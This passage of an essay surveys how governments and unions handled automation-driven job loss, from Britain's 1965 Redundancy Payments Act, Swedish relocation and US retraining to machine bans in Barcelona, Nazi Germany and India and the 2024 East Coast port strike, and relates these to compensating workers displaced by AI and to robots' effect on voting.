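Brazil's generals gave pensions to rural workers who could not vote them out. Elected governments that promoted automation in the 1950s and 1960s had stronger reasons to help workers, because those who might lose their jobs could vote, and many belonged to unions that could stop a factory or a port. Britain gave displaced workers a lump sum, Sweden paid them to move, and the United States paid to retrain them. On the American West Coast, dockworkers sold their employers the right to mechanize. Japan's government also offered help to displaced coal miners, but still faced one of the longest and most violent strikes in the country's history.

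### Severance pay in Britain

Harold Wilson, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, made technology the theme of his conference speech in Scarborough on October 1, 1963. He said the Britain of the coming scientific revolution would have "no place for restrictive practices" (Ledgerwood, 2023, *Harold Wilson*), meaning things like union rules on how many people had to work on a machine. According to Time's *Great Britain*, there were gasps when he added that the party had no room for Luddites. He wanted the country to create 10 million new jobs in a decade to keep up with automation.

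The Conservative government held much the same view. In an exchange that July, which Hansard (1963) records, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that automation affected people in particular industries, and that this was why training and redundancy provisions mattered. He did not expect it to raise total unemployment. ("Redundancy" is the British term for losing a job because the work has disappeared.)

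Labour took office in 1964 and passed the Redundancy Payments Act the next year. Ray Gunter, the minister of labour, told the Commons that people in the early Industrial Revolution had accepted displacement, such as that of the hand-loom weavers, as one of the hazards of a worker's life. He thought workers acquired rights in their jobs, much as owners have rights in their property, and deserved compensation when they lost those jobs. He also had an economic reason for the bill. According to Hansard's *Redundancy Payments Bill*, he complained of "too much over-manning" and did not want the cost of compensation to deter firms from buying equipment that would let them employ fewer people.

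Ministers knew that new machines would cost particular workers their jobs, and they passed a law partly to make those job losses easier. Unemployment was low, and they expected growing industries to hire the workers other firms let go. One member of Parliament later described the law as an attempt to "anticipate potential Luddite-ism" (Hansard, 1969).

Root (1987), in *Britain's redundancy payments for displaced workers*, cites an estimate that fewer than one in six workers had a severance scheme before the Act. Ten years before the Act, a large carmaker dismissed 4,900 people with two days' notice and no compensation.

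Under the Act, an employer had to pay anyone with at least two years' service whose work had disappeared, whatever the reason. Workers past the state pension age got nothing, and neither did anyone who unreasonably refused suitable alternative work from the same employer. The formula was:

payment = w × (½a + b + 1½c)

Here w is weekly pay, capped at £40, and a, b and c are the years of service at ages 18 to 21, 22 to 40, and 41 or over. Only the last 20 years of service counted.

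For example, a machinist earning £20 a week, about the average for a male manual worker in 1965, might lose his job on his 52nd birthday after 24 years with one firm. His payment would be based on his last 20 years, with a week's pay for each of the nine years before he turned 41 and a week and a half's pay for each of the 11 years after. He would receive £20 × 25½ = £510, or about six months' pay.

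His employer did not bear the whole cost. All employers paid a small weekly levy into a Redundancy Fund, which refunded two thirds of the payment for years before 41 and seven ninths of the payment for later years. The machinist's employer would get back about £377 and pay £133. With these fractions, an older worker cost an employer no more to dismiss than a younger one with the same service and wage:

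| Both earn £20 a week and have 15 years' service | Aged 40 | Aged 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the worker | £300 | £450 |
| Employer's share under the 1965 Act | £100 | £100 |
| Employer's share after 1969 | £150 | £225 |

Gunter did not want the higher payments to discourage firms from hiring older people. But the payments also gave older workers a reason to volunteer for redundancy, and their employers had no reason to refuse. The share of redundant workers who were over 40 rose from about 60 percent in 1963 to 70 percent in 1968. Roy Hattersley, a junior minister, thought volunteering was often short-sighted, because an older worker would struggle to find another suitable job. The Fund was also running a deficit. Hansard's *Redundancy Rebates Bill* records that the government proposed a flat 50 percent refund, which would make older workers more expensive to dismiss. The government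 rejected the employers' request to cut the payments themselves.

Root concluded that the Act made dismissals easier. Unions had typically fought redundancies, but many members now wanted the money, so union officials bargained for larger payments instead. In an official survey, 79 percent of union leaders and 46 percent of employers thought the Act had reduced workers' resistance.

The evidence from strikes is weaker. The official study compared redundancy strikes in the five years before and after 1965, but Santosh Mukherjee pointed out in *Through No Fault of Their Own* (1973) that 1962 had been an exceptionally bad year. He considered the effect on strikes unproven.

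The payments worked best while other jobs were easy to find. By the mid-1980s, unemployment was about 13 percent, and the average statutory payment of £1,758 was worth less than 11 weeks of a full-time man's average earnings. Roughly half of redundant workers got no statutory payment, mostly because they had been in their jobs for less than two years.

### Moving workers in Sweden

British redundancy pay helped firms shed workers once they had decided to, while Sweden's policy also pressured weak firms to close. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO), presented the plan to LO's congress in 1951. They wanted to combine full employment with low inflation, and they thought workers should give up protection of particular jobs in return for help finding better ones.

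In the Rehn–Meidner model, the government uses taxes and spending to keep profits and prices from rising too fast. Unions bargain for equal pay for equal work, regardless of what each firm can afford. For example, if an efficient sawmill can pay 12 kronor an hour and a weaker one only 8, both could survive by bargaining separately. With a common wage of 10 kronor, the weaker mill has to modernize or close, while the efficient mill keeps an extra 2 kronor per hour of work that it can invest in expansion. The state pays for displaced workers to retrain and move to where firms are hiring.

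Sweden came close to this model from the late 1950s, when LO and the employers bargained centrally and the National Labour Market Board expanded its training courses and moving grants. Taxpayers funded the programs, and well-paid workers in profitable firms also gave up income by accepting smaller raises than their employers could have afforded. The Board helped people who were unemployed or likely to become so, without requiring proof that a machine had taken their job.

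Many of the people who had to move lived in Norrland, in northern Sweden, where chainsaws and tractors were reducing the need for forestry and farm workers. Most of the new jobs were in factories farther south. Northerners joked that the Board's initials, AMS, stood for *Alla måste söderut*, "everyone must go south", and protesters adopted the slogan *Vi flytt' int'*, "we're not moving". Moving grants could cover a family's expenses, but they could not make up for leaving relatives or for the decline of the family's old village.

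Workers who still had jobs were also discontented. In December 1969, nearly 5,000 miners at LKAB, the state-owned iron company in the far north, walked out without their union's approval and stayed out for almost two months. They objected to their pay and to how managers treated them.

Sweden's government began subsidizing investment in the north in 1965, and a 1974 law made dismissals harder nationwide. Both measures shifted the country away from a model in which workers moved to where the jobs were.

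It is hard to say whether Sweden's retraining in the 1960s worked, because nobody evaluated it carefully at the time. *Does Active Labour Market Policy Work?* (2001), a review by Lars Calmfors, Anders Forslund and Maria Hemström, concluded that training in the 1990s probably did not improve participants' chances of finding work. But Sweden was then in its worst slump since the 1930s, and many people took courses to keep their unemployment benefits. The results are therefore weak evidence about the 1960s, when employers were short of workers.

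### Retraining in the United States

American politicians began to worry about automation during a period of high unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959 (Commentary, *Automation and the State*). Unemployment reached 7 percent at one point in the early 1960s (The Wilson Quarterly, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). In June 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, told trade unionists in Michigan that companies and unions could not solve the problem alone and called for "a national solution" (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, 1960).

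As president, Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 for a four-year program to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers. He made the request in the same speech that proposed landing a man on the moon (Conversable Economist, 2014). Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962. The federal government paid for courses and gave some trainees a weekly allowance, roughly equal to unemployment benefit, for up to a year. At first, the allowance went mainly to unemployed heads of households with at least three years' work experience, who were the kind of workers machines might have displaced.

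Then unemployment fell, and many experienced workers found jobs without the program. From 1963 Congress and the Labor Department increasingly directed it toward young people and the poor. It had enrolled nearly two million people by 1973, when another program replaced it, but many of them had never held a steady job.

The best-known evaluation, the economist Orley Ashenfelter's *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978), used Social Security records to compare people who began classroom training in 1964 with other workers. The comparison was difficult because the trainees' earnings had dropped just before they enrolled, so some would probably have recovered without training. Ashenfelter estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by perhaps half as much after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no clear decline. A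 man who worked full time typically earned about $6,000 a year, so these gains would not have made up for losing a well-paid job.

In 1964 Congress also created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, who led the autoworkers' union, the economist Robert Solow, and IBM's Thomas Watson Jr., who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), went well beyond retraining. It recommended that the government act as an "employer of last resort" for people who could not find work and guarantee every family a minimum income. It also proposed a national computer system for matching people with jobs, and permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas.

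The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that the country should not deliberately slow technology. He pointed to modern farm machinery, which had pushed many Black families off the land and into cities just as factories were cutting the jobs they could have taken. He thought the country had accepted technology for its benefits without fully dealing with its harms.

Congress enacted neither the job guarantee nor the guaranteed income. By the time the commission reported, unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent, and the Vietnam War was expected to lower it further. Bowen insisted that the problem remained urgent, but there was no longer a large group of unemployed voters demanding a solution. The House of Representatives did pass Richard Nixon's plan for a family income floor in 1970, but it failed in the Senate. Congress funded temporary public jobs in the 1970s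 and ended them in the early 1980s.

### A bargain on the West Coast docks

Longshoremen on the West Coast negotiated compensation directly with the companies that wanted to mechanize. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had strict rules about how its members handled cargo. In some ports, longshoremen could insist on unloading and restacking pallets that arrived by truck already stacked. Other rules set the minimum number of men in a gang and the maximum weight of a load.

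By the late 1950s the union's leader, Harry Bridges, believed it could not defend these rules indefinitely and should sell them while they were still worth something. In October 1960 the ILWU and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It allowed the employers to change most of the rules and bring in new machinery in return for $5 million a year for five and a half years. With an earlier payment of $1.5 million, the total came to $29 million.

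Some of the money went to early retirement and to bonuses of $7,920 for long-serving men who retired at 65. The rest guaranteed longshoremen 35 hours' pay a week if machines left them short of work. The employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman.

Both parties gained financially from the agreement. Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that productivity rose quickly and that employers saved far more than they had paid. Trade grew, partly because of shipments to Vietnam, so the longshoremen never needed the pay guarantee. When the agreement ended in 1966, the union divided the unused money among the registered men.

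The agreement left out the "B men", who had only partial registration, and the casual workers below them. B men did much of the heaviest work and got the jobs that fully registered "A men" did not take. They had no vote in the union, no share of the fund and no guarantee against layoffs. In 1963 the union and the employers removed about 80 B men in San Francisco from the register, and the men fought the decision in court for years without success. The agreement also did nothing for people who would have become longshoremen if the ports had kept hiring as before.

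The A men's satisfaction did not last either. Shipping containers spread faster than anyone had expected in 1960, and employers began keeping skilled crane operators on permanent payrolls instead of hiring them through the union's hall each day. Longshoremen struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972. The new contract guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and gave B men a guarantee for the first time, of 18 hours. (East Coast longshoremen took a harder line in 2024 and 2025, opposing automation itself.)

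The agreement, which the federal government neither designed nor paid for, is still the clearest case of workers receiving a share of the gains in advance. It depended on a union that could close every port on the coast.

### The Miike strike

Japan's coal miners had a strong union too, but their employer wanted to weaken it. In the 1950s imported oil was becoming cheaper than Japanese coal. A 1955 law set up a program to buy and close inefficient mines and concentrate production in the better ones, where owners could mechanize. In 1959 government officials and mine owners agreed on a plan to cut the price of coal by 1,200 yen a ton by 1963. They expected the plan to eliminate about 100,000 miners' jobs.

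The government passed a law in December 1959 to help miners who lost their jobs find work elsewhere, and it later paid for training, moving costs and housing. Mining companies offered severance pay to miners who volunteered to leave.

The conflict came at Miike, the country's largest coal mine, on the southern island of Kyushu. Too few miners volunteered to leave, so the mine's owner, Mitsui, dismissed nearly 1,300 in December 1959. About 300 were union activists whom the company accused of obstructing production. Mitsui locked the workers out in January 1960, and the union went on strike.

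In March, several thousand miners formed a rival union and agreed to go back to work. That same month, a gangster stabbed one of the strikers' pickets to death. By July, some 10,000 police officers faced about 20,000 pickets blocking the bunker that held the mine's coal. A government labor commission then proposed a settlement that upheld the dismissals but offered a little more money to those who resigned. The striking union gave in, and the strike ended on November 1.

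Three years later, a coal dust explosion at Miike killed 458 people. Survivors and union members blamed cuts in the staff who kept the tunnels safe.

The Miike miners' refusal makes more sense given that they would have lost the people who organized their strikes, and with them the means to enforce the company's promises. More severance pay would not have solved that problem. The West Coast longshoremen, by contrast, kept their union and their hiring hall, so they could strike again if employers broke the agreement.

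Miike has an important limitation as a precedent for AI, because imported oil eliminated more Japanese coal jobs than machinery did. The government also kept helping displaced miners after it had won. In 1963 it began issuing them a passbook that entitled them to an allowance for up to three years while they looked for work. The number of coal miners in Japan fell from about 300,000 in the late 1950s to fewer than 50,000 by the mid-1970s, and no mine closure after the Miike strike led to another on that scale.

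### Why workers may not believe the promise

Economists would describe the Miike miners' difficulty as one of time inconsistency, the same problem that would have made it hard for the Swing rioters to believe a promise of higher wages. Foreign Affairs' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), an essay that Beatrice Magistro co-wrote, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, applies the idea to AI. The argument has five steps:

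1. Before a technology is in wide use, workers can delay it through strikes or votes, so the people who would gain from it have a reason to promise compensation.
2. Most of the compensation falls due later, after the workers have stopped resisting.
3. By then, removing the technology would be very expensive. The winners have more power than before, and displaced workers no longer have jobs from which to strike.
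4. Keeping the promise now costs money and brings the winners little in return, so they underfund it or abandon it.
5. Workers can see this coming, so they may resist a technology that could have left everyone better off.

The essay makes the first four points, and the fifth follows if workers think as far ahead as politicians do. In an example with invented numbers, a machine would bring its owners 100 and cost the displaced workers 40. The owners promise to pay the workers 50, which would leave both groups better off. But once the machine is running, keeping the promise would cost the owners 50, while breaking it would cost them only 10 in protests and bad publicity. The workers should accept only if they think the chance of payment is at least 80 percent, since 0.8 × 50 = 40, and if they think it is lower, they will fight the machine.

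Congress created trade adjustment assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by trade, in 1962, when Kennedy wanted union support for lower tariffs. The conditions were so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened them in 1974 but let the program lapse in 2022.

Distrust of this kind is common in the debate about AI. In *From Universities to the Vatican, the AI Backlash Can’t Be Ignored*, vanden Heuvel (2026) asks who believes that people displaced by AI will get more support than autoworkers and textile workers did. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says the way technology has affected many Americans over the last 20 years makes them doubt they will be among the winners.

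Paying in advance, the obvious remedy, is risky for the owners, because the workers in the example could take the 50 and then resist the machine anyway. The West Coast employers reduced this risk by paying in yearly installments while the union gave up its rules, so neither side had to trust the other for long.

Governments can also make a promise harder to break by turning it into a legal entitlement. Britain's redundancy pay formula outlasted the government that introduced it, and it reappears with the same age bands in the Employment Rights Act 1996, under *Amount of a redundancy payment*. Governments reduced the refunds to employers and ended most of them in 1986, but they kept the payments to workers.

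Later British governments let inflation erode redundancy payments. In 1965, the limit on the weekly pay used to calculate them was £40, about twice a male manual worker's average earnings. By 1986 the limit was £155, a little less than the average full-time man had earned the year before. The Spectator (1978) complained that inflation had eroded the payments and that most workers and unions set a very low price on their jobs. An entitlement therefore binds later governments more firmly if the law requires them to raise it with wages.

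Strong unions can enforce a promise that the law does not cover, as the longshoremen did in 1971. They protect outsiders, such as the B men, less reliably. Their power also depends on employers still needing some of their members. A port with cranes still needs crane operators, but a company that could replace nearly all of its office staff with AI might have little to fear from a strike.

The argument as a whole faces good objections. Displaced workers keep their votes, and a government that breaks its promise to them may need other workers to believe its next one. Research by Yotam Margalit on American retraining suggests that compensation may also win votes. And governments have sometimes become more generous after displacement began. Japan gave miners new allowances after defeating them at Miike, and Sweden added aid for the north when people complained about having to leave it. The argument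 predicts that governments will be tempted to break their promises, but whether they do depends on how much political power the losers retain.

Another objection is that a binding promise can waste money by committing it before anyone knows who will need it. The longshoremen's guarantee fund protected them against a shortage of work that never came, and British workers received redundancy pay even if they started a new job the next day. Hattersley defended this as compensation for disruption, but a government with little money might reasonably prefer to help people who are still unemployed.

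AI could make it more dangerous both to delay compensating displaced workers and to commit to compensation early. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the economy so radically that it breaks democratic institutions. Voters could not then enforce a promise that a government had put off fulfilling. If AI instead displaces few people, a large compensation fund set up in advance would have tied up money that could have been better spent.

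### Compensation for AI displacement in 2026

No national government appears to have created a payment specifically for workers displaced by AI. These workers mostly have to rely on older or more general programs. Britain's redundancy law applies whatever the reason the work disappeared, so a worker displaced by AI can claim the same kind of payment as the machinist of 1965. In 2025, Singapore began offering up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months to lower- and middle-income people who lost their jobs. In the United States, a 2025 law extended federal Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026.

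These programs would miss many of the people whom AI might affect first. The *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that new graduates are having more trouble finding a first job than at any time in almost ten years. If companies use AI instead of hiring beginners, those people have no job to lose, so a payment based on years of service gives them nothing. They are in much the same position as the young men who might have become longshoremen after 1960.

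Proposals go much further than the law. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups possible policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace workers does not justify delaying help. *The Coming AI Backlash* recommends retraining and new income support, paid for by taxes on large AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

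Some AI companies have made proposals of their own. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas that included adjustment assistance for displaced workers and, if the disruption became severe, public investment funds with stakes in AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* attributes the growing ambition of such proposals to the companies' expectation that voters will be angry about missing out on a boom. If so, the companies are at the first step of the time-inconsistency argument, when they still have a reason to promise compensation.

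Some of the proposals would be harder to abandon than others. Congress can cut a training program in any year's budget, as easily as it ended the public jobs of the 1970s. A public fund that already owned shares in AI companies would be harder to abolish, particularly if it had begun paying every citizen a dividend. But the dividend would also go to people who had lost nothing, so each displaced worker would get less than they would from a program of the same size for displaced workers only.

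Voters seem to prefer retraining. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* describes an experiment in which Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They wrote 81 scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed prices and employment in different ways, gave each person four at random, and asked which policies the government should adopt. Retraining scored about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, ahead of regulation and social spending. American Republicans, however, most favored restrictions on immigration.

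People may agree on retraining partly because the word is vague. Magistro asks whether it means teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. Teaching an accountant to use AI costs little but is useful only while firms still want accountants. Preparing the same person to become a nurse takes years, during which someone has to pay the household's bills. The allowances of 1962 covered only part of those bills, and for no more than a year.

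## When governments slowed or banned machines

Some governments have restricted machines rather than offer displaced workers severance pay or retraining, and they did so long after the period to which Frey dates the technology trap. Spain's authorities imposed a ban in Barcelona in 1854 that lasted less than a year, and the Nazi government imposed one in 1933 that lasted a quarter of a century. Politicians in India and the United States later helped workers hold off computers and automated cranes.

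### Spinning machines in Barcelona

In the early 1850s, many of Barcelona's skilled cotton spinners ran mule-jennies. Steam turned the spindles, but the spinner had to push a heavy carriage back by hand and control how the yarn wound. A newer version, the self-acting mule, did both automatically, so mill owners could replace skilled spinners with lower-paid workers.

In July 1854, as an army revolt brought down the government in Madrid, crowds burned several Barcelona factories. The authorities imprisoned and deported some of those involved, but according to El Nacional this only raised tensions, and spinners and weavers together shut down the textile industry for three weeks. That summer the captain general, the highest military authority in Catalonia, gave way and banned self-acting machines. By autumn, union members held posts in Barcelona's municipal bodies, as El Lokal (2024) notes in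 a history of the spinners' leader, Josep Barceló.

Mill owners appealed to Madrid, and the new national government overruled the ban within a year. A harsher captain general, Juan Zapatero, then took over in Barcelona. In June 1855 the authorities executed Barceló for his alleged part in a robbery and murder, and Zapatero suppressed the unions. Workers responded in July with Spain's first general strike, which lasted about ten days. Their main demand was the right to organize, because without it they could hardly defend any limit on machines. They did not get the ban back, and the unions split soon afterward.

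The ban probably made little difference to how Catalan mills spun cotton. Garcia Balañà, in *La fabricació de la fàbrica*, found that mules rose from 22 percent of Catalonia's cotton-spinning machines in 1841 to 92 percent in 1856–57. His figures combine self-acting mules with the older kind, so they don't show how many months the owners lost to the ban. They do show that the older mules, which the strikers were defending, were themselves fairly new.

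### Cigars in Germany

Germany had about six million registered unemployed when Hitler took power in January 1933. His government's first large job-creation law, in June, required contractors on public projects to use human labor rather than machines where they could. In July the government restricted machinery in cigar making, a trade of small workshops in poor rural districts. Around 13,000 people worked in tobacco between Offenburg and Emmendingen alone, according to the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum's *Machine Shop*, and Sweden and the Netherlands were already exporting machines that could replace them. The museum thinks the government wanted to save jobs and also saw the propaganda value of doing so.

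The cigar workers had not forced the government to pass the law. The Nazis had destroyed the independent unions in May, two months earlier, and nobody could safely strike.

Rearmament soon removed the original reason for the ban. By 1936 arms factories were short of skilled metalworkers, and the government began to press industry to use less labor, but it never repealed the cigar law. The Bundestag's *47. Sitzung* (1958) records that West Germany's parliament repealed it that October, without debate and with one vote against. The law probably lasted so long because cigars didn't matter to the war economy and, after the war, the small producers who worked by hand had good reason to want it kept.

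The law kept machines out, but many workshops closed anyway. Well into the 1950s, workshops on the Upper Rhine with 10 or 20 employees still made cigars almost entirely by hand, according to the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum's *Inszenierung*. There were 2,912 tobacco firms in 1949, 1,969 in late 1953, 1,521 in mid-1956 and 738 in September 1958, according to official reports in the Statistische Bibliothek, an online library of German statistics. Between 1949 and 1953, small and medium cigar makers closed most often. The 1958 figure counts registered firms and the others mostly count firms at work, so the final drop may be somewhat exaggerated. About three quarters of the firms had gone before the law meant to protect their workers lapsed.

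### Computers in India

The Life Insurance Corporation (LIC), India's state-owned life insurer, installed a computer in Bombay in November 1965 and ordered another for Calcutta. The All-India Insurance Employees' Association called a one-day strike against the computers for November 25, 1966. The day before the strike, the finance minister, Sachindra Chaudhuri, told parliament that the government expected the two computers to eliminate 383 jobs over three years and create 225, a net loss of 158. LIC hired about 1,500 people a year, and he promised that nobody would be dismissed, lose pay or have to move to another city (Lok Sabha, *Proposed Strike by LIC Employees on 25th November, 1966*, 1966).

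Members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, had good reasons to doubt him. Ranen Sen, who represented part of Calcutta, said the oil company Caltex had made its staff a similar promise, then declared many of them surplus within about three years. Indrajit Gupta pointed out that the Calcutta and Bombay offices held only about 2 million of LIC's 12 million policies. If LIC had computerized everywhere and lost jobs at the same rate, the figure of 383 would have risen to about 2,300, and the net loss to about 950. Even that was less than one year's hiring, but it mattered to people hoping for a clerical job in a country with far too few of them.

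The government was willing to discuss anything except whether LIC should have the computers. Members complained that LIC had decided to automate in 1964 but held talks only in 1966, although a 1958 agreement between government, employers and unions required consultation first. In August a member of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1966), had warned that staff in several states had resolved to resist the machines physically.

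The national government kept its position after a general election in early 1967. In March the new finance minister, Morarji Desai, told the Lok Sabha (1967) that he saw no reason to reconsider, and the house voted down a resolution to ban automation.

In Calcutta the workers won anyway. *Thinking Together* (2003), published in the Communist Party of India (Marxist) weekly People's Democracy, credits their campaign with stopping the computer's installation. A former LIC manager quoted in Business Standard's *40 years ago...And now* recalls that the computer reached the city but the Communist state government would not let LIC use it. The two versions may describe different stages. After a coalition that included the party took office in West Bengal in March 1967, LIC could not count on the state's police to clear a path for the machine. The strikers also had only one building to watch, much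 as opponents of AI now gather around data centers.

*People's Democracy* also credits the campaign with forcing the national government to appoint a committee on automation under the economist V. M. Dandekar. The newspaper says the committee's *Report of the Committee on Automation* (Dandekar, 1972) recommended that employers negotiate with unions before bringing in computers. According to a book quoted in *Deccan Herald*, Charan Singh, finance minister in 1979, went further and refused to let a contractor computerize income tax because it might cause unemployment.

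Unions also kept most machines out of the banks. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984), only the State Bank of India had been able to use even simple mechanical aids on a large scale. In September 1983 the banks' association and the main bank employees' union agreed on terms for mechanization, and the committee kept its plans within those terms. Banks then introduced machines in stages. The 1991 Project's *Report of the Committee on Mechanization of the Banking Industry* describes plans to add 6,000 branches in 1988 and 1989, with training and job security for staff.

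Employers and unions had begun to negotiate the reversal before Rajiv Gandhi, who usually gets the credit for it, became prime minister in October 1984. The Reserve Bank had appointed its committee, and the bank union had signed its agreement, more than a year earlier. Gandhi sped up the change. Within weeks of taking office, his government cut duties and controls on computer imports, and LIC began to computerize in earnest that decade.

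### Cranes on the East Coast

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck at ports from Maine to Texas, which handle roughly half of America's containerized imports. They wanted higher pay and tighter limits on automation. The presidential election was five weeks away. President Joe Biden refused to use his legal power to suspend the strike and urged the employers to pay more. After three days the employers offered a raise of 62 percent over six years, the union went back to work, and the two sides put off the dispute over automation until January.

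Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December, after winning the election. He then wrote on social media that the money automation saves is nowhere near the distress it causes American workers. The parties settled in January 2025, and nearly 99 percent of the union's voting members approved the contract in February.

The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. Employers may bring in semi-automated cranes only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protection, and they must create union jobs alongside the new cranes. The six-year contract, now in its third year, runs until September 30, 2030.

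Trump's support gave the union leverage, but no statute limits port automation on the East Coast, so the terms last only as long as the union can renew them. This makes the case weaker evidence than the others that governments block machines. It is still good evidence that a politician can oppose one labor-saving technology and favor another, since the White House published its AI Action Plan six months after the port settlement.

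### What the successful workers had in common

People usually explain such delays by high unemployment, by workers who can stop something valuable, by a lack of foreign competition or by a coming election. Each was present in at least one of these cases, but each was also present somewhere that the machine spread anyway:

| Condition | Where a limit followed | Where the machine spread anyway |
|---|---|---|
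| High unemployment | German cigar making, 1933 | American cotton farming, 1930s |
| Workers who could stop something valuable | East Coast ports, 2024 | Miike coal mine, 1960 |
| Little foreign competition | Indian insurance and banking | South African maize farming, 1970s |
| An approaching election | East Coast ports, 2024 | Britain, 1965–66 |

Unemployment gives a government a reason to protect jobs, but not necessarily the jobs of people without power. In the 1930s Hitler's government protected cigar makers, while Roosevelt's sent money to landlords who were replacing sharecroppers with tractors and wage labor. India had widespread unemployment in both 1966 and 1984, so unemployment can't explain why the banks changed course.

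The ability to stop work seems to matter more, provided the employer has no substitute. The Miike miners lost partly because Japan could burn imported oil. Importers can send some goods through the West Coast or Canada instead of New York, but they can't reroute half the country's containers at short notice. West Coast longshoremen had just as much power over their ports, yet terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now run automated equipment. Their union had sold its members' consent, first in 1960 and again in a 2008 contract that allowed automated terminals.

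Employers sheltered from competition can put off buying machines or do without them, but protection doesn't stop them from buying. LIC had no competitor, the government owned most large Indian banks, and Catalan mills sold cloth behind high tariffs. White South African farmers were also protected from imports, yet they still bought combine harvesters.

Harold Wilson's government had a tiny majority when it chose redundancy pay over limits on machines, and it won a much larger one in March 1966. Three months before an election, India's ministers refused to give up LIC's computers. Biden and Trump had an easier choice, because the employers, many of them foreign shipping lines, would pay for any concessions.

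That last point may explain more than any of the four conditions. The officials who gave way seldom bore the losses themselves. Barcelona's captain general calmed his city at the mill owners' expense, and West Bengal's politicians pleased clerks at the expense of policyholders all over eastern India. The Norfolk magistrates of 1830 could pass some of the cost of giving up threshing machines on to farmers. In all three places, the central government was farther from the trouble, worried about exports, property or efficiency, and wanted the machines. Germany doesn't fit this pattern, because its central government imposed the limit itself, though in an industry too small to affect its larger plans.

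None of these governments tried to stop machines in general. The Lok Sabha had a chance to vote for that in 1967 and declined. A limit on one machine in one trade costs the rest of the economy little, which is probably why these limits could last.

### What delay cost and what it bought

Nobody seems to have estimated the financial cost of any of these delays, but the Reserve Bank of India recorded how slow paperwork affected the banks. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books. The final version of the weekly return that showed whether banks were obeying the law arrived four to six months late. Only half of the returns on local lending plans had come in after a year. The central bank was therefore setting policy with old numbers.

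The committee that collected these figures wanted computers, but it also described another cause. Bank branches had multiplied from about 9,000 in 1969 to 45,700, and each had to fill in some 1,300 returns a year, many of which required the same information in slightly different forms. Reducing the number of returns would also have helped. The banks handled the growth partly by hiring, which raised their costs but gave clerks work. Their staff grew from 220,000 in 1969 to 594,000 in 1980.

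In Germany, the tobacco museum blames the ban for leaving cigar makers unable to compete with the rest of Europe. The Upper Baden association still had 77 producers in 1955, and 58 of them took government money to close over the next two years. The survivors had to start with second-hand foreign machines. Some of the decline would have happened without the ban, because smokers were switching from cigars to cigarettes. Many small workshops would also have closed sooner if machines had been allowed, since a few large factories could have made all the cigars Germans still wanted.

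Ports may lose little by waiting to automate. A McKinsey survey, *The future of automated ports* (2018), found that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered productivity by 7 to 15 percent, and that the savings often failed to repay the investment. If those results still hold, East Coast employers are giving up some wage savings, but importers aren't losing much speed.

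The best argument for delay is that losing a job does less harm at some times than at others. A German cigar maker displaced in 1933 would have joined six million unemployed. One whose workshop closed in the 1950s would have looked for work as West German unemployment fell from about 11 percent to under 4 percent, though a woman in a remote village may not have found much nearby. In India, the unions used the years of delay to negotiate job security. *People's Democracy* defends the 1966 campaign on those grounds, and says the union later accepted computers at LIC after talks. Its case is weaker because LIC had already promised in 1966 that nobody would be dismissed, so the union gained only a better reason to believe that promise.

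Whether a delay helps workers also depends on whether young people keep entering the trade. Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers, a new machine would leave work for 400, and 40 workers retire each year. If the government delays the machine for ten years and employers hire nobody during the delay, 600 workers remain and the machine displaces 200 of them instead of 600. If employers replace everyone who retires, the machine still displaces 600, many of them young people who learned the trade during the delay. The East Coast contract ties new cranes to new union jobs, so the ILA may have at least as many jobs to defend in 2030 as it had in 2024.

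## How automation has changed votes

Indian clerks and East Coast longshoremen could hold off machines because their unions could stop work. Most factory workers who have competed with robots since the 1990s had no such power, but they could vote. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how robots affected their votes. Most have found that robots helped the radical right, meaning parties that oppose immigration and are hostile to the political establishment. The estimated effects are usually a few percentage points.

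### Measuring exposure to robots

Ballots don't record who has lost a job to a machine, so researchers estimate how much robots should have affected each area. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, did this for the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States, areas within which most people both live and work. They combined census data on which industries people worked in with counts of industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics. Their formula is:

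exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (share of local workers in the industry) × (robots the industry added nationwide per 1,000 workers)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which car makers install many robots and other employers hardly any:

| | Robots added nationwide per 1,000 workers | Share of workers in town A | Share of workers in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 15 | 6% | 1.5% |
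| Everything else | 0.1 | 94% | 98.5% |
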